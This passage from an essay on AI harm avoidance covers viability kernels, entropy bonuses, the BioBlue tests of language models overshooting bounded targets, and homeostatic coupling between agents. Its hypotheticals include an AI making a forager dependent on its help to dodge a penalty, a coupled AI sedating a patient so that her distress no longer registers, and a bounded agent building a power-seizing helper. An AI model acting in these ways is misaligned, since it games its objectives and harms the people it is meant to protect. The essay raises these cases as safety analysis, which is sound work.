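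In a version of the hovering spaceship with continuous heights and thrusts, the algorithm had nearly found the true set of safe actions after 250 trials, 8% of which ended in a crash. With a simulated running leg it needed 500 trials, and again 8% failed. Along most of the boundary, the number of safe actions shrank gradually, so the algorithm could infer the boundary's location without often crossing it. Where the boundary was abrupt, the algorithm had to fail repeatedly to locate it.

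Heim and colleagues can't guarantee that their method is safe until its estimate has converged. They recommend it for machines whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small walking robots.

### A bonus for keeping actions available

Designers often give a learning system a bonus for varying its actions, so that it explores more. The system then maximises

total reward + α · total entropy,

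where entropy measures how unpredictable its choices are, and α, called the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. *Viability of Future Actions* shows that this bonus has a useful side effect. If unsafe actions are off limits, the entropy in any state is at most the logarithm of the number of safe actions. On a grid with four possible moves, that limit is 1.39 in the open and 1.10 beside a cliff, where only three moves are safe. The bonus therefore steers the system away from places where it would have few safe choices.

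On such a grid, raising the temperature produced longer routes further from the cliff. A second experiment used a pendulum that earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. At a higher temperature, it balanced closer to upright and withstood stronger random disturbances. A simulated hopping robot also became harder to knock over, but it hopped more slowly and sometimes stood still.

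The paper supports the link between entropy and resistance to disturbances with these experiments, not with a proof. It does prove that a large enough penalty makes the most likely action safe in every viable state. A system that chooses at random among its actions will still occasionally pick an unsafe one, and the penalty has to rise with the temperature.

### When the kernel belongs to someone else

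All these methods keep a machine within limits that its designer has set. A rule against harm concerns the limits of other agents, and it would be unacceptable for an AI to learn a patient's limits by exceeding them in 8% of its trials.

An AI could learn from deaths and recoveries that happened anyway, but survival is stronger evidence than death. If a patient survived for ten years from a certain state, that state was in the ten-year kernel, provided the record includes everything that mattered. If she died, the record shows only that what she and her doctors did was not enough, and something else might have saved her.

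Penalising an AI for another agent's death also teaches it the wrong kernel. Suppose an AI that can carry food loses points if the forager dies. It would learn to keep the forager in states from which the forager can survive *with the AI's help*. It could then move the forager to cell 4 with energy 3, where the forager would die if left alone, and avoid the penalty by continuing to bring food. To detect this loss of viability, the AI would need a second estimate of the kernel that excludes its own future help.

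The entropy bonus has a similar gap, because it rewards variety in the AI's own safe actions. Rewarding an AI for variety in another agent's safe actions would come close to maximising that agent's empowerment.

### Language models with homeostatic targets

Some researchers hope that AI systems with bounded needs will be less likely to take what others need. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep to bounded targets when told to. The study used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four kinds of task. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps on each kind.

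In the homeostasis tasks, a quantity drifted up and down at random, and at each step the model chose how much to add to it. The model received a score, which fell as the quantity moved away from its target in either direction. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two, both repeatedly let one grow far beyond its target.

In one run, GPT-4o mini let the second quantity rise to 287 above its target by step 28. Soon afterwards, it began increasing the amount it added by 5 units at almost every step, until it was adding 325 at a time. By step 99, the quantity was 10,984 above its target. In another run, the same model kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps before the second began to climb, finishing 227 above its target.

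In another task, the model divided 10 units per step between two goods, each worth less the more of it the model already had. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku was giving everything to the first good by step 11 and kept doing so until the end, when the totals were 1,076 and 154. A hint about balancing the two goods improved the results considerably but did not prevent every failure. In the last kind of task, harvesting a food supply that grows back, one model took too little and the other took too much, though never enough to use up the supply.

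Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are confused, or may copy the pattern of their own earlier answers. Copying seems the better explanation for the run with steps of 5, because the model's score was getting worse the whole time. The paper presents examples of failures rather than overall scores, and today's models are far more capable, so we can't infer much from the results about how often a current model would fail. But they show that telling a model to keep something within bounds does not guarantee that it will.

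*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a forum post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, also describes eight earlier grid-world tests by Pihlakas. In some of these, several agents share resources, and one failure tested for is using up a shared supply. This is closer to viability harm than drifting from a target, since an agent that eats all the food can push the others out of their kernels.

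### Bounded goals and unbounded helpers

One objection to homeostatic goals is that an agent with bounded goals may still build an unbounded optimiser. An AI with the goal of having exactly 100 paperclips could build a second, more powerful AI with the open-ended goal of making their loss as unlikely as possible. The second AI might seize a power station to do this, even though the first would never exceed its target.

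Pihlakas's general case for homeostatic goals, summarised by Pihlakas and colleagues, provides a partial answer. An agent has less reason to do anything extreme when its goals are bounded and it has several to balance. If it also had to keep its energy use and number of machines within set ranges, building a powerful helper would probably push them out of range.

This protects only what the designer has made into a variable. A helper that used little energy but drained the hiker's spring would not disturb any of the first AI's targets. The designer could also tell the AI that a 99% chance of having 100 paperclips is good enough. Once it had reached 99%, the AI would have no reason to build the helper, but also no reason not to.

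### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tried a more direct way to make one agent protect another. Their agents learn to reduce a drive, which measures distance from a set point, as in the theory of Keramati and Gutkin. In some of the experiments, an agent's drive also included half of its partner's:

D = D(self) + 0.5 · D(partner).

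In the simplest experiment, only one of the two agents could reach food. At each step, that agent could eat or pass food to its partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low, with a 10% chance per step of dropping from high to low. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row. Only agents with the coupled drive shared often. Those that could also observe their partner's energy shared more selectively, passing food when their partner was low.

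In a second experiment, the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions to a partner that could not move. The agent could observe five numbers that served as its partner's outward expression, but not the partner's energy itself. The table shows how long both agents survived on average.

| What the agent had | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Information about its partner, but no coupling | 342–356 |
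| Coupling, but no separate information | 2,147 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 |

The ranges cover two ways of presenting the information. A partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 333 steps, so information alone seems to have produced almost no help. In a third experiment, both agents could move, but an accident could immobilize either one. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an injured partner.

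The agents could interpret each other's expressions because the same formula produced both. Each learned how its own expression related to its own energy, then used this to infer its partner's energy from its partner's expression. When Yoshida and Man left out this learning, the coupled agents survived for only about 1,100 to 1,600 steps on average. An AI that has never been thirsty could not learn to recognise the hiker's thirst this way.

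Coupling also protects a set point instead of a kernel, so a coupled AI would be driven to feed a hunger striker and would ignore the theft of the hiker's water until she became thirsty. Since the AI estimates need from expression, it could also reduce its own drive by changing the expression, for instance by sedating a groaning patient instead of treating her. The simulated agents couldn't do anything like this, so the experiments don't show whether they would have.

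### What estimation errors do

Suppose the forager is on cell 3 with energy 4, and an AI wants to take 1 unit without knowing how much energy the forager burns per step. If the true rate is 1, the forager still gets home. If it is 1.6, the theft kills the forager, which runs out of energy on cell 1. Without the theft, it would have reached cell 1 with energy 0.8 and then stepped onto the food. The table shows what happens when the AI assumes different rates.

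| Rate the AI assumes | AI's verdict on the theft | Result if the true rate is 1 | Result if the true rate is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Correct | It permits a fatal theft |
| 1.6 | Fatal | It blocks a harmless act | Correct |
| 2.1 | No harm, because the forager is already doomed | Correct by luck | It permits a fatal theft |

Slightly underestimating the kernel blocks harmless acts. Overestimating it permits harm, and so does underestimating it badly, as with the errors of a grid.

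Errors in a test for harm become more dangerous when an AI searches through many plans. Suppose the test wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans. If it checks 100 harmful plans and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it passes at least one. Even without malicious intent, an AI's search may produce many harmful plans because they are the quickest way to do the task.

A stricter test also blocks more harmless acts. Suppose 100 of every million acts an AI considers would push someone out of her kernel. A test that catches 99 of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would block 9,999 harmless acts. Some of those might be valuable, such as advising a patient to start a new medicine, so a cautious AI could leave people worse off than a slightly less cautious one.

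### Intensive care and ordinary life

A patient in intensive care is probably the easiest human case. Monitors track her heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen continuously, and doctors know roughly which values are fatal. Her options are mostly the treatments the unit can give, which staff can list. If she is unconscious, her knowledge hardly matters. The relevant period may be only a few days. An AI could plausibly estimate whether halving the dose of a drug that supports her blood pressure would endanger her, and how long nurses would have to reverse the change.

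Even here, the monitors do not measure how much strain her heart could still bear, or detect an infection that nobody has looked for. Past records can also mislead. Doctors give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so patients on a high dose may die more often even if the dose helps them.

Suppose instead that an AI advising a city on its budget recommends cancelling a bus route that a woman takes to dialysis three times a week. Whether losing the route pushes her out of her kernel depends on whether she could drive, pay for taxis, stay with her sister or have treatment at home, and on whether she knows that the hospital runs a minibus. No instrument measures these things, and an AI that tried to find them out for everyone would have to monitor people so closely that the monitoring could itself harm them.

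The city's health statistics might show how many more patients miss dialysis when they lose their transport, and how much this shortens their lives on average. From these figures the AI could estimate the loss of expected survival time for patients as a group, but it could not tell whether this woman still has a way to reach treatment.

The AI can protect her without mapping her whole kernel, because a single workable plan is enough to show that she is viable. It could check that the minibus stops near her home, has a free seat at the right times and will keep running, and that someone has told her about it. The hospital has a list of its dialysis patients, so the AI could make these checks for all of them before the route closes. The checks would not help a man whose neighbour takes the same bus to bring him his insulin, because he is not on the list.
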